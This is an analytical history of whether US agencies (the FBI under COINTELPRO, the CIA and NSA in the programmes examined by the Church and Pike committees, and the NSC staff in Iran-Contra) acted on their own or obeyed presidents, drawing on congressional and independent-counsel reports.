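The Bureau started the first programme in 1956, partly out of frustration with the courts. It had helped to prosecute Communist Party members under the Smith Act, a law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government, until Supreme Court rulings made such cases practically impossible to win. The rulings limited what the Bureau could do openly, but they also pushed its officials towards secret methods that would never come before a judge.

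The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) shows that the FBI targeted people and groups well beyond those named in the programmes' titles, and told outsiders little about what it was doing.

| Programme | Years | Who became a target | Documents showing that the Bureau informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1956–71 | Party members, but also civil rights leaders whom the Bureau considered insufficiently anti-communist | Letters in 1958 and 1961, notes for a 1958 Cabinet briefing, notes for House budget hearings |
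| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Party members and outside sponsors of antiwar demonstrations | None |
| "White Hate" groups | 1964–71 | Mainly the Ku Klux Klan | Letters in 1965, 1967 and 1969, notes for a House budget hearing |
| "Black Nationalist" groups | 1967–71 | The Black Panthers, King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference and most black student groups | None |
| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Student radicals, underground newspapers and the whole of Antioch College | None |

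Bureau headquarters approved 2,370 actions. Many were petty, such as mailing magazine articles to college administrators, but others could ruin or endanger people. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery, pressed employers to dismiss them and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. In January 1969 headquarters wrote to its Chicago office about an anonymous letter telling a street gang leader that the Black Panthers planned to kill him. Headquarters said it hoped he would take "retaliatory action". Bureau records listed at least four assaults as "results" of the programmes.

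Supervisors weighed the risks. The agent in charge of the New Left programme said that before recommending a letter to a spouse, he would ask how much breaking up the couple would disrupt the movement. They didn't ask whether the action was legal. William Sullivan, who ran the Bureau's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he never raised the question or heard anyone else raise it. The inspectors who reviewed the programmes were not instructed to look for constitutional violations. Internal monitoring kept headquarters informed of what its staff were doing, but headquarters mainly judged an action by whether it might embarrass the Bureau.

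Every Bureau witness the staff questioned said he had been under great pressure to do something about a threat that ordinary law enforcement could not handle. Their testimony partly supports the idea that the Bureau was serving its principals, who did want less violence and less communism, but it doesn't show that those principals chose the Bureau's methods.

The programmes drew on the FBI's domestic intelligence files. The Church Committee reported that headquarters had developed over 500,000 of them, many covering several people or groups. The Bureau opened 65,000 of these files in 1972, the year Hoover died. It investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for more than 25 years for possible communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that the NAACP tended to avoid communists.

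Between 1960 and 1974 the Bureau handled more than 500,000 investigative matters under its "subversive" category, though that figure counts leads followed by different field offices separately. Very little of this work led to court, and nobody had been prosecuted since 1957 under the main laws that were supposed to justify it. The Bureau was plainly no longer following Stone's 1924 rule that it should concern itself with crimes and not opinions.

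### What attorneys general and presidents knew

When the Church Committee asked who outside the Bureau had known about COINTELPRO, the Bureau searched its files for proof that it had told anyone. It had a strong incentive to find some, since evidence of approval would have spread the blame.

A handful of letters and briefing papers record what Hoover told the Eisenhower administration about the FBI's programme against the Communist Party. In May 1958 he wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and to an aide of President Eisenhower that the programme was meant to "promote disruption" in the party. He explained that informants stirred up arguments and that the Bureau mailed out anti-communist literature anonymously. Notes for a Cabinet briefing that November added that the Bureau had passed names to the tax authorities, who had opened 262 investigations. There is no record that anyone objected,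 so the administration probably knew the outline of the programme and was content with it.

Later notices were vaguer. In September 1965 Hoover wrote to Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach that the Bureau was "seizing every opportunity to disrupt" the Klan. His example of a "typical" action was a tip to an insurance company about a kickback scheme, which might have been ordinary police work. Katzenbach replied the next day, praising the Bureau's informants but not mentioning disruption. The Bureau treated this as approval of the programme. Katzenbach told the Church Committee that he knew of no improper activities, and asked why Hoover would have sought permission from attorneys general who didn't share his politics and wouldn't have condoned his methods.

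Ramsey Clark, the next attorney general, received a ten-page memorandum in 1967. One sentence, in a section on Florida, mentioned removing Klan leaders and "provoking scandal" through informants. Clark testified that he either had not read the memorandum or had not read it carefully. Cartha DeLoach, a senior Bureau official, said he had also briefed Clark in person, but Clark denied it. DeLoach usually wrote a memorandum after such conversations, but the Bureau could not produce one.

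The evidence about what Congress knew is just as uncertain. Hoover's notes for his secret testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee were explicit in some years. The notes for the 1963 budget described "psychological warfare" against the Communist Party, including getting its hall bookings cancelled at the last minute and giving friendly reporters embarrassing questions to ask. But no transcripts of these sessions exist. Someone had crossed out some passages in the notes and underlined others, and the Bureau couldn't explain what the marks meant. If Hoover read the notes aloud, a few members of the House knew a good deal about the programme, and no objection from them is recorded.

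None of the letters or notes mentioned the techniques most likely to hurt people. The Bureau found no evidence that it had informed anyone about the Socialist Workers, Black Nationalist and New Left programmes. The head of the COINTELPRO unit said he was sure Hoover had briefed every attorney general and president orally, but couldn't remember a date or a subject. These three programmes are the best evidence that the Bureau escaped control by the officials it answered to.

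The attorneys general were partly to blame for the Bureau's autonomy. Those who received hints of what it was doing didn't ask for more, and the Bureau took their silence as permission. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the Bureau was doing. Another said that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped it. If he was right, giving attorneys general more information would not have been enough to restore control.

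Hoover ended the COINTELPRO programmes in 1971, after burglars stole files that threatened to expose them. Even after his death, the Justice Department had trouble finding out what had happened. When it reviewed the programmes in 1974, its lawyers worked from summaries prepared by the Bureau, which omitted the targets' names. The lawyers could check only a sample against the original documents. Attorney General William Saxbe then announced that most of the activities had been legitimate.

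### The campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved the Bureau's wiretaps on Martin Luther King, but the Bureau also ran its own campaign against King. Mandelbaum, writing in Persuasion, cites Kennedy's approval as evidence that Hoover acted with his superiors' consent. Kennedy also received political information from the wiretaps. Some of King's associates had communist connections, which was the Bureau's official reason for its interest in him.

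In August 1963 the FBI's own Domestic Intelligence Division described communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement as an "obvious failure". Hoover took this to mean that the influence was "infinitesimal" and rejected the assessment. The Bureau then changed its position, although the facts had not changed significantly, and Hoover told Congress that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important". Congress was therefore relying on a claim that reflected Hoover's wishes more than his staff's evidence.

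On August 30, 1963, two days after King's "I have a dream" speech, the division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". By early 1964 the Bureau had decided to destroy his influence and to pick a new leader for black Americans. Its agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms, which Brownell's 1954 ruling allowed them to do without the attorney general's approval. According to the Church Committee, the Bureau mailed King a tape made from these recordings in November 1964. One agent testified that the aim was to break up his marriage. King and his advisers took the accompanying note as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

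The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. continued until his death in 1968. The Bureau tried to discredit him with members of Congress, foreign leaders, churches, universities and the press. In March 1968, headquarters warned its field offices that King might become a "messiah" for black nationalists if he abandoned nonviolence. The Church Committee concluded in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* that the Bureau's sustained use of these tactics against him broke the law.

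Kennedy's wiretap approval makes him partly responsible for the surveillance, but it is much weaker evidence that he or anyone else outside the Bureau authorised the plan to destroy King. Officials in the executive branch and Congress had some chance to question what the Bureau was doing because they saw some of its hostile material about King, but the Bureau was using that material to try to turn them against him.

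The Bureau also distorted its intelligence on opposition to the Vietnam War, but this time to suit the president's opinion rather than to advance Hoover's. Its reports emphasised communist efforts to influence the protesters and played down the fact that communists did not control most of them. This went along with a view President Johnson had already expressed.

### The defeat over foreign intelligence

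Hoover was much weaker when he wanted something he didn't already have. The Bureau had run an intelligence service in Latin America during the Second World War, and Hoover wanted to extend it worldwide, but Truman refused. In January 1946 Truman set up a separate arrangement for foreign intelligence, and Congress created the CIA the following year.

Blain attributes the defeat to three connected causes: Truman resisted the idea, the war had produced other agencies with ambitions in the same field, and the main decision-makers strongly disliked anything that resembled an American Gestapo.

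The episode also suggests that Hoover's power came from running domestic programmes that would continue unless somebody found out about them and took the political risk of stopping them. He couldn't start a worldwide service in secret, because it needed the approval of the president, who had other agencies to choose from. Truman didn't break with Hoover over the proposal, however. In December 1946, less than a year after the decision, Hoover was sending the White House information about a former Roosevelt aide's attempts to influence Truman's appointments.

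### The Huston Plan

By 1970 President Nixon's staff thought the Bureau was doing too little about antiwar protest and political violence. Hoover had cancelled the Bureau's own mail-opening programme in 1966 and had formally ended its burglaries against domestic groups around the same time. Tom Charles Huston, a young White House aide, worked with Sullivan and officials from other agencies on a plan to remove such restrictions. The plan called for opening mail, breaking into buildings, expanding electronic surveillance and using more informants on college campuses. A permanent committee of several agencies would coordinate the work.

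Hoover signed the agencies' joint report but added footnotes objecting to many of the options. Nixon approved most of them anyway. Hoover then took his objections to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had not known about the plan. Mitchell persuaded Nixon to withdraw his approval five days after giving it.

In this case the FBI's autonomy stopped Nixon from carrying out an unlawful scheme, at least in the form he had approved. He could have dismissed Hoover or repeated the order, but he deferred to an agency head whose answer he didn't like. That fits Carpenter's description of autonomy quite closely.

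Hoover's motives were less admirable than the result. Huston later told the Church Committee that nobody had objected to the mail openings and burglaries as illegal or unconstitutional. Hoover had allowed such methods for decades, but by 1970 he seems to have worried more about exposure and about taking the blame for other agencies' operations. A committee with authority over domestic intelligence would also have weakened his control of it.

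The plan's defeat changed less than it appeared to. The agencies had told Nixon in their joint report that mail opening had stopped, but the CIA was still opening letters and the Bureau was still receiving material from them. The CIA continued after Nixon withdrew his approval. Hoover had stopped the president from giving the Bureau new orders, but he could still expand its surveillance on his own. In November 1970 Bureau headquarters ordered investigations of every member of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student organisation, and of every Black Student Union, whether or not they had been involved in disorder.

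## Did the CIA and NSA abuses exposed in 1975 and 1976 defy presidents or obey them?

The CIA collects intelligence abroad and carries out covert action, which means influencing foreign events while hiding the government's part in them. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. The law barred the CIA from operating inside the United States. Yet by the early 1970s both agencies had spent decades collecting Americans' letters and telegrams. After newspapers reported on domestic spying, the Senate and the House each set up a committee in 1975 to investigate. The committees disagreed about whether the agencies had acted on their own, partly because they studied different operations.

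### What the two committees could see

Frank Church's Senate committee had six Democrats and five Republicans. CIA director William Colby released his employees from their secrecy oaths when they dealt with the committee, and Church agreed that his investigators would sign secrecy agreements. But President Ford's White House insisted on approving the CIA's replies to Congress in advance, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that collects declassified documents. In March 1975 Church asked for 20 of the agency's special studies, and the White House marked 11 for refusal, including one on the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Under guidelines from the same month, investigators would be briefed on material that concerned the president but would not receive the documents.

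A written order from a president would most likely have been among the hardest papers for the committee to get. If the committee found no such order, that is only weak evidence that the CIA acted without one.

The first chairman of the House inquiry, Lucien Nedzi, already headed the subcommittee that oversaw the CIA. In June 1975 the New York Times revealed that Colby had briefed him two years earlier on the agency's own list of its possible illegal activities. According to Philip Agee's introduction to the Pike Committee's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992), Nedzi had not told the rest of his subcommittee. In July the House replaced his inquiry committee with a new one under Otis Pike, which had to finish by the end of January 1976.

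In *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*, CIA historian Gerald Haines (1998) describes relations between Pike and the executive branch as open warfare. Pike insisted that Congress could declassify documents itself. In September 1975 his committee published part of a CIA summary that had misjudged Egypt's intentions just before the 1973 war with Israel. The CIA objected to four words about Egypt's "greater communications security" because they implied that the United States could monitor Egyptian communications. Ford cut the committee off from all classified documents and forbade officials to testify. He restored access two weeks later, after Pike agreed that the president would make the final decision on publishing classified material. Pike later maintained that the agreement didn't cover his final report.

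The committee voted in January 1976 to publish that report, and the New York Times printed large parts of a draft. On January 29 the full House voted 246 to 124 to withhold it until the president certified that it would not harm the CIA's intelligence activities. "The House just voted not to release a document it had not read," Pike complained. Daniel Schorr, a television reporter, gave a copy to the Village Voice, a New York weekly, which published it in February. House investigators never found out who had leaked it.

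Congress was therefore divided about how much control it wanted. Most House members voted to give the president a veto over a report on agencies that answered to him. The political mood had also changed since December, when Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, was killed. The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability* says that White House officials and retired intelligence officers used his death against the investigations, and that reform had lost almost all its momentum within three weeks.

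### The mail

According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*, CIA and FBI officials started all their mail-opening programmes without prior authorisation from a president, an attorney general or a postmaster general. Some programmes began without approval from the agencies' own leaders.

An early case shows how this worked. Ford had appointed the Rockefeller Commission, under his vice president, to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States. The commission found that in a December 1953 memorandum, the agency's security staff said they were ready to photograph both sides of letters at the post office and suggested asking Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, to help get the Post Office's approval. At the time, the agency was already opening some of the letters.

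Senior officials knew this was illegal. Time's *Rocky's Probe* quotes a 1962 CIA memorandum warning that "a flap would put us out of business immediately". During one operation in San Francisco, CIA officers smuggled letters out in their bags, and the postal official present apparently didn't notice.

The agencies also kept some of the responsible officials ignorant. At hearings in October 1975, the Church Committee questioned John Gronouski, postmaster general from 1963 to 1965. Neither the CIA nor the FBI claimed to have told him about the mail openings, even though a Senate subcommittee was looking into privacy and the mail while he was in office. His ignorance was useful to the CIA because he could honestly assure Congress that he knew of nothing wrong.

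In 1968 the CIA intercepted a letter to Richard Nixon, then a presidential candidate. Two years later, he received the agencies' joint report for the Huston Plan, which falsely stated that mail opening had stopped. The Church Committee notes that the report also correctly called the practice illegal and proposed resuming it.

This is good evidence that the CIA deceived a president. It is weaker evidence that the agency defied his wishes, because Nixon was willing to approve mail opening when he thought it had stopped. He withdrew his approval of the whole plan after Hoover objected, so it is hard to say what he would have done about the mail alone. But only the CIA and the FBI knew the programme was still running, so Nixon could not decide whether to stop it.

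### CHAOS, telegrams, soldiers and tax files

By contrast, the CIA began Operation CHAOS, its collection of information on American protest movements, in 1967 under White House pressure for intelligence about foreign influence on dissent. This account comes from Libreria Elias' *Church Committee*, a bookseller's description of a volume credited to the committee, which is thin support for an important point. *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of American counterintelligence, reports that the agencies found no evidence that foreigners controlled American radical groups.

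If the White House did apply that pressure, CHAOS was a case of obedience, at least at the start. But a president who asks whether foreigners are behind the protests has not necessarily asked for a computer index of 300,000 people. Tom Charles Huston, who wrote Nixon's surveillance plan, later told the Church Committee that such work risked moving "from the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign".

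Army intelligence expanded its work in much the same way. It was looking for information on possible civil disorder, but collected anything that related "even remotely" to people or groups active in places where disorder might occur. Its agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they suspected a local dissident might be there. Others infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado. The Army also kept files on Senator Adlai Stevenson and Congressman Abner Mikva because they had attended peaceful political meetings.

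The NSA's telegram programme depended on three private companies, which secretly handed over messages that Americans had sent, received or routed through the United States. The Church Committee found that the programme violated the Communications Act of 1934. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, opened some investigations for political reasons. The FBI obtained one protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke a tax investigation to keep him away from the Democratic National Convention.

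| Programme | Scale | Who started it | Who was kept in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening, 1953–73 | Nearly 250,000 letters opened and photographed; almost 1.5 million names indexed | CIA officials, without prior approval from outside the agency | Nixon in 1970, at least one postmaster general, and the letter writers |
| Operation CHAOS, 1967–73 | About 300,000 people indexed; files on some 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups | The CIA, reportedly under White House pressure | The people indexed |
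| NSA telegram collection, 1947–75 | Millions of telegrams | The NSA and its predecessors, by secret arrangement with three companies | The senders |
| Army files, mid-1960s to 1971 | An estimated 100,000 Americans | Army intelligence | The people on file |
| IRS political files, 1969–73 | More than 11,000 people and groups | The IRS | The taxpayers |
| Assassination plots | Five foreign leaders | US officials; the committee never established who ordered Castro's killing | The commission that investigated President Kennedy's murder |

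The Church Committee's summary of these programmes names no president who ordered the NSA, Army or tax work. This doesn't show that the agencies defied anyone. The committee also found that presidents and attorneys general had given intelligence agencies broad instructions, demanded quick results and set few limits, so an agency could do a great deal that no president had ordered without disobeying a president.

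### The assassination plots and plausible denial

The Church Committee published *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* in November 1975. Ford's White House had tried to block it, according to The Guardian's *Documents reveal Gerald Ford’s effort to block report on CIA assassination plots* (2025).

*Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*, by Nicholas Horrock in The New York Times, gives the Senate committee's main findings. Officials in Washington had started plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, and had become involved in plotting that led to the deaths of Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam, Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic and General René Schneider of Chile. Assassins killed all of these men except Castro, but the committee found no evidence that any of them died because of a plot American officials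 had started.

The plots against Castro began under President Eisenhower and continued under President Kennedy. The CIA recruited Mafia figures to help. Gary Hart, a Democrat on the committee, recalled that after many hours of testimony from officials of both administrations, the committee could not establish who had given the order to kill Castro. Robarge (2021), in *Interview with Former US Senator Gary Hart*, asked him about three explanations from the testimony: the CIA had acted on its own, a president had authorised the plots, or the CIA had misunderstood what a president wanted. Hart chose presidential authority, "broadly defined". He said presidents' wishes usually reached the agency as euphemisms, and compared them to the English king Henry II supposedly asking who would rid him of a troublesome priest, after which four of his knights murdered the Archbishop of Canterbury.

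Hart had heard the testimony, but he was speaking 45 years later. He also said he had believed even at the time that political orders were behind the agencies' excesses. His answer is an informed opinion and can't settle the question.

The difficulty comes from plausible denial, the practice of arranging an operation so that the president can credibly claim he didn't know about it. A president or an aide says that a foreign leader is a problem and that something should be done. Nobody uses the word "kill" or writes an order. CIA officers decide what the president must have meant and avoid reporting the details to him. If the plot becomes public, the president's aides can say that he never approved an assassination, and the officers can say that they believed he had.

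Investigators would find much the same evidence whether or not a president had wanted an assassination. In either case, there would be no written order, the aides would deny approving one, and the officers would have good reason to claim that they had authority. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the missing order about whether the CIA was obeying. The plots continued under a second president, but that does not help much either, because the agency could have been pursuing its own policy or both presidents could have wanted Castro dead.

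Plausible denial also weakens a president's control. He can't easily punish an officer for going too far if his own instructions were deliberately vague, and he can't check on an operation without learning things he may later want to deny. This gives the CIA more freedom to act on its own and still claim, perhaps sincerely, that he approved.

The CIA withheld the Castro plots from the Warren Commission, which investigated Kennedy's assassination. Dulles, by then a former CIA director, sat on the commission. According to Hart, he knew about the plots and the Mafia's part in them but didn't tell the other members.

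### The toxins

The closest case to plain disobedience of a clear presidential order is the CIA's storage of biological toxins. Nixon ordered the government to destroy its stocks, and the CIA kept some. *Church Committee Reports*, the AARC Public Library's catalogue of the committee's publications, lists the first volume of hearings as "Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents".

The usual excuses don't work well for the CIA's keeping the toxins. Nixon's order was explicit, so the CIA could not say that it had inferred a different wish from a hint. The White House had pressed for intelligence on protesters, but it was not pressing for any results that required the toxins. Nixon's order also required the CIA to take a specific step, destroying the toxins, and the CIA did not take it.

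The CIA's leaders may not have chosen to defy the president, since an employee could have kept the container in the storeroom without telling the director. In that case, the president's order would have failed inside the agency, and the director would have lost control of his staff as well. Either way, the White House could not independently check the storeroom and depended on the CIA to report that it had complied. Nixon had depended on the agencies in the same way when they told him that they had stopped opening mail.

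The toxin case proves that the CIA could disobey a direct order without the president finding out. But it involved only one order and a few storage containers, so it is poor evidence of how often the agency did so in its larger operations.

### The "rogue elephant"

Pike said after his committee's investigation that the CIA "never did anything the White House didn't want." When the investigation began, he had privately thought the agency was out of control, and Church had publicly compared it to a "rogue elephant", a description Church later abandoned. Pike's committee examined ten years of covert action, looking closely at the 1972 Italian elections, aid to the Kurds in Iraq, and Angola. It found that officials had approved operations irregularly and carried them out carelessly, and that presidents and their advisers had sometimes forced them on a reluctant CIA. According to Haines, the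 committee's report concluded that the agency, "far from being out of control", had been "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President" and his national security adviser.

As the CIA's historian, Haines had some reason to emphasise a finding that cleared his employer, and he gives much space to officials' complaints about Pike's young staff. But he also defends the committee's main recommendations and criticises the agency for ignoring its own reviews of its failures. Pike's conclusion is more persuasive because he had expected the opposite and had fought the CIA for months.

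His "never" is still too strong, given the mail and the toxins. The committee gathered its evidence on covert action largely by examining the White House bodies that approved operations, so it was much less likely to find an operation that the CIA had never submitted for approval. Pike's finding is therefore strong evidence about major operations abroad, but weak evidence about programmes that the agency hid from the White House.

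The Church Committee's final report said the agencies had often committed abuses under pressure from senior officials in the executive branch and Congress, but had occasionally started improper activities themselves and concealed them from people they had a duty to inform. It also said that clear lines of authority and proper procedures for reporting and review would have prevented systematic abuses. The committee's decision to blame both sides fits the evidence better than either Church's phrase or Pike's, since CIA officials started the mail programme on their own but White House pressure apparently led to CHAOS. However, a bipartisan committee might also have blamed everyone to avoid a quarrel about particular presidents.

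Even if Pike was right about the president, Congress had little control over the CIA. The head of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told Pike's committee that he had no idea how much the CIA spent. The committee's report put spending on foreign intelligence at three or four times the figure Congress had received. Congress was partly responsible for its lack of control. The Church Committee found that Congress had seldom asked how the agencies used the money it gave them.

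## How did White House staff run the Iran-Contra operations outside Congress's control?

The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's committee for foreign and military policy. Its staff works in the White House under the national security adviser, whom the president appoints without Senate approval. Between 1984 and 1986, members of this staff supplied weapons to rebels in Nicaragua after Congress banned military aid to them, and sold American missiles to Iran to try to free hostages in Lebanon.

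The most detailed account is the 1993 final report of Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel (a prosecutor a court appoints when the Justice Department may have a conflict of interest). One part of the report, the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, reconstructs both operations step by step.

### How the work moved to the White House

The rebels, known as the Contras, were fighting the left-wing Sandinista government that took power in Nicaragua in 1979. President Reagan wanted to support them, but most of the House of Representatives did not. Congress restricted aid to the Contras through a series of Boland Amendments, named after Representative Edward Boland. The first, in late 1982, barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. In December 1983 Congress capped the aid at $24 million for the fiscal year. Reagan lost any real chance of raising the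 cap in April 1984, when the public learned that the CIA had secretly mined Nicaragua's harbours.

The strictest version became law in October 1984. It prohibited using funds available to the CIA, the Defense Department or "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. The CIA and the Defense Department withdrew large numbers of staff from Central America.

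The amendment didn't name the NSC staff, so the administration's defenders could argue that the ban didn't cover them. But the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* concludes that organising support for the Contras violated the ban. The NSC staff was also harder for Congress to watch than the CIA, because the staff's head had not had a confirmation hearing and the staff had no covert action budget for a committee to examine.

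The NSC staff had begun this work before the ban. By May 1984 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, had persuaded Saudi Arabia to give the Contras $1 million a month. He told his assistant Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel, to arrange a secret bank account for the money. According to McFarlane, Reagan wanted the Contras kept alive "body and soul".

CIA director William Casey seems to have welcomed North taking over the agency's role. But some of the evidence comes from North, and Casey became fatally ill before he could give his own account. In written answers to the Office of Independent Counsel, Reagan said he had never authorised anyone to transfer the CIA's Contra work to the NSC.

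### Money that Congress hadn't voted

Saudi Arabia doubled its payments in February 1985 and eventually gave $32 million, more than the last annual sum Congress had approved. Taiwan gave $2 million. Two fundraisers, Carl Channell and Richard Miller, collected money from wealthy Americans through a tax-exempt foundation, and North helped by arranging White House briefings and photographs with Reagan. About $1.7 million of the money they raised reached accounts North controlled.

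At a White House meeting in June 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz warned that asking foreign governments for money might be an impeachable offence. McFarlane agreed that nobody should approach another country without legal advice, but did not mention the Saudi money he had already obtained. The next day, the attorney general advised that other governments could give their own funds if the United States did not promise to repay them. This advice makes the foreign donations easier to defend than North's later role in buying and delivering weapons.

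At first, a Contra leader named Adolfo Calero spent the Saudi money. In June 1985 North told him that Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, would buy the weapons from then on. Secord and his business partner Albert Hakim ran a group of shell companies and Swiss bank accounts known as the Enterprise. It acquired aircraft, hired crews and built a secret airstrip in Costa Rica. Some of its crews also delivered the humanitarian aid that Congress had approved in August 1985, which gave the weapons flights cover.

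### False answers to Congress

By August 1985, newspapers were reporting that North was advising the Contras and helping supply them. Two House chairmen, Michael Barnes and Lee Hamilton, wrote to McFarlane asking whether this was true. A search of NSC records turned up several memoranda by North that supported the reports. McFarlane and North considered altering the memoranda. McFarlane then kept them from Congress and denied the reports in a series of letters. North told a CIA official that McFarlane had "just perjured himself for me".

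The next year, another congressman introduced a resolution demanding information about the staff's contacts with the Contras. John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane, replied that the staff was obeying the letter and spirit of the law. On August 6, 1986, North met 11 members of the House Intelligence Committee and denied that he had raised money or given military advice. The members accepted his answers, Poindexter sent him a message saying "Well done," and the resolution died.

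Press reports had alerted members of Congress, and they had responded, which they rarely did with Hoover's FBI. But they relied on the people they suspected to tell them the truth. They could have tried to subpoena North's memoranda, though the White House would probably have resisted.

### Missiles for hostages

According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Iran Contra Affair* (2022), the Lebanese group Hezbollah kidnapped the CIA's Beirut station chief in March 1984 and six more Americans over the following year. In June 1985 Reagan publicly promised never to make concessions to terrorists, but by late August he had approved an Israeli proposal to trade missiles for the hostages. Israel would sell American-made missiles to Iran, the United States would replace them, and Iran would use its influence in Lebanon to free the hostages.

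Israel delivered 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and the kidnappers released one hostage. In November a European country held up a shipment of anti-aircraft missiles by refusing landing rights. North turned to the CIA, which used an airline it secretly owned to fly 18 missiles to Tehran. They were not the kind the Iranians wanted, and no hostages were released.

The CIA legally needed a finding, a presidential authorisation for covert action, for the flight. On December 5 Reagan signed one that approved the flight after the fact, a practice Congress banned in 1991. He also directed the CIA not to tell Congress.

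The departments that would normally have handled such a deal had serious doubts about it. Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the sales. Pentagon staff wrote a memorandum questioning whether the November shipment was legal. The CIA had warned other agencies in 1984 not to deal with the Iranian middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, and a lie-detector test confirmed its low opinion of him. But Reagan wanted to continue, and North was willing to run the operation.

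The law required notice to Congress if Israel resold American weapons, or if the United States sent Israel replacements worth more than $14 million. In January 1986 the White House changed its method with a new finding, under which the Pentagon would sell missiles to the CIA at cost and Secord would sell them to Iran as the CIA's agent. Reagan again decided not to notify Congress. From the start of the sales to November 1986, the kidnappers released three hostages, but terrorists seized two more Americans in September 1986.

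### Where the money went

Ghorbanifar agreed to pay $10,000 for each anti-tank missile in the first direct sale. The Pentagon charged $3,700, and North falsely told it that Secord would receive only $6,000. For a later order of spare parts, North multiplied the true cost by 3.7. The figures below come from the Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances*.

| Sale in 1986 | Paid to the Enterprise | Passed to the US government | Left after expenses |
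|---|---|---|---|
| February: 1,000 anti-tank missiles | $10.0 million | $3.7 million | $5.6 million |
| May: spare parts for Iran, replacement missiles for Israel | $16.7 million | $6.5 million | $9.2 million |
| October: 500 anti-tank missiles | $3.6 million | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $30.3 million | $12.2 million | About $16 million |

Israel paid $1.7 million of the total, so the Iranian side deposited about $28.6 million. Much of this was borrowed money that Adnan Khashoggi, a Saudi financier, had raised for Ghorbanifar. In June 1986 the Iranians obtained an American price list and refused to pay the full price for the spare parts, leaving the lenders millions of dollars short.

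Walsh considered the $16 million surplus stolen government money, because the United States owned the weapons and Secord was only its agent. He could prove that $3.6 million of it went to the Contras, because from February 1986 the Enterprise had spent at least $6.7 million on them but received only $3.1 million for that purpose. He thought at least another $1.1 million had probably gone to them. Together, these amounts were less than a third of the surplus.

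The Enterprise's accounts still held $7.8 million when the Swiss government froze them. Secord and Hakim had mixed money from all sources, so nobody can say where each dollar went. Over 1985 and 1986, each received about $2 million in profits and other benefits, plus large cash payments.

The partners in the Enterprise, North's private contractors, set up a shell company with almost the same name as their Portuguese arms supplier, so that their mark-ups would look like payments to the supplier. In the summer of 1986, the Enterprise paid $3.1 million for a shipload of weapons that it never delivered. It sold them for $1.2 million to a dealer acting for the CIA, which did not know who the seller was. The partners still shared more than $861,000 in supposed profits. The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Flow of Funds* attributes this profiteering to the decision to run foreign policy "off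 the books". By avoiding Congress's auditors, North also gave up an independent check on his contractors.

### Exposure and shredding

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down an Enterprise plane carrying weapons. The only survivor, Eugene Hasenfus, told them he worked for the CIA. American officials truthfully denied this, but lied when they said they didn't know who was behind the flights. Twelve days later, Congress released $100 million in new aid to the Contras.

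On November 3 a Lebanese magazine reported that McFarlane had secretly visited Tehran. Both congressional intelligence committees demanded briefings, and on November 21 Casey and Poindexter misled them about the 1985 shipments. The same day, Attorney General Edwin Meese asked the NSC for its records. Poindexter destroyed the only known signed copy of the December finding, and North shredded stacks of documents.

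North missed one of his own memorandums, from April 1986, which explained how profits from the Iran sales could go to the Contras. Two Justice Department lawyers found it the next day. Meese and Reagan announced the diversion on November 25. Poindexter resigned, and the White House sent North back to the Marines.

### What the inquiries said about Reagan

Reagan appointed a commission under former senator John Tower, which reported in February 1987. It found no evidence that Reagan knew what North was doing for the Contras, but criticised the president for supervising his staff poorly. It could not prove that the diversion had happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Tower Commission Report* (1987), and said $22.8 million from the arms sales was unaccounted for. Walsh had to wait almost a year for the Swiss records that resolved much of this uncertainty.

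Select committees of the House and Senate held televised hearings in 1987 and reported that November. Their majority blamed a "cabal of zealots" within the NSC staff. It also held Reagan ultimately responsible, because he should have known what his national security advisers were doing even if he did not.

Walsh argued in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations* that both operations followed from Reagan's own policies and that senior officials knew about them, rejecting the idea that a small cabal was responsible. He had better evidence than the committees, including private notes by Weinberger and by aides to Shultz that investigators obtained only in the early 1990s. These notes are strong evidence that senior officials knew about the Iran sales. Walsh conceded that there was little evidence that the council's members knew about most of the Contra supply operations,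 although none of them opposed the policy.

The Office of Independent Counsel's *President Reagan* finds no proof that Reagan knew about the diversion or about North's control of the supply network. Poindexter testified that he had approved the diversion without telling Reagan but thought Reagan would have agreed. North testified that he believed Reagan had authorised it. Walsh doubted that Reagan would have put up with Iran's repeated failures to free the hostages unless he knew the sales were helping the Contras. This is only an inference, and Reagan's intense concern for the hostages could also explain why he continued the sales.

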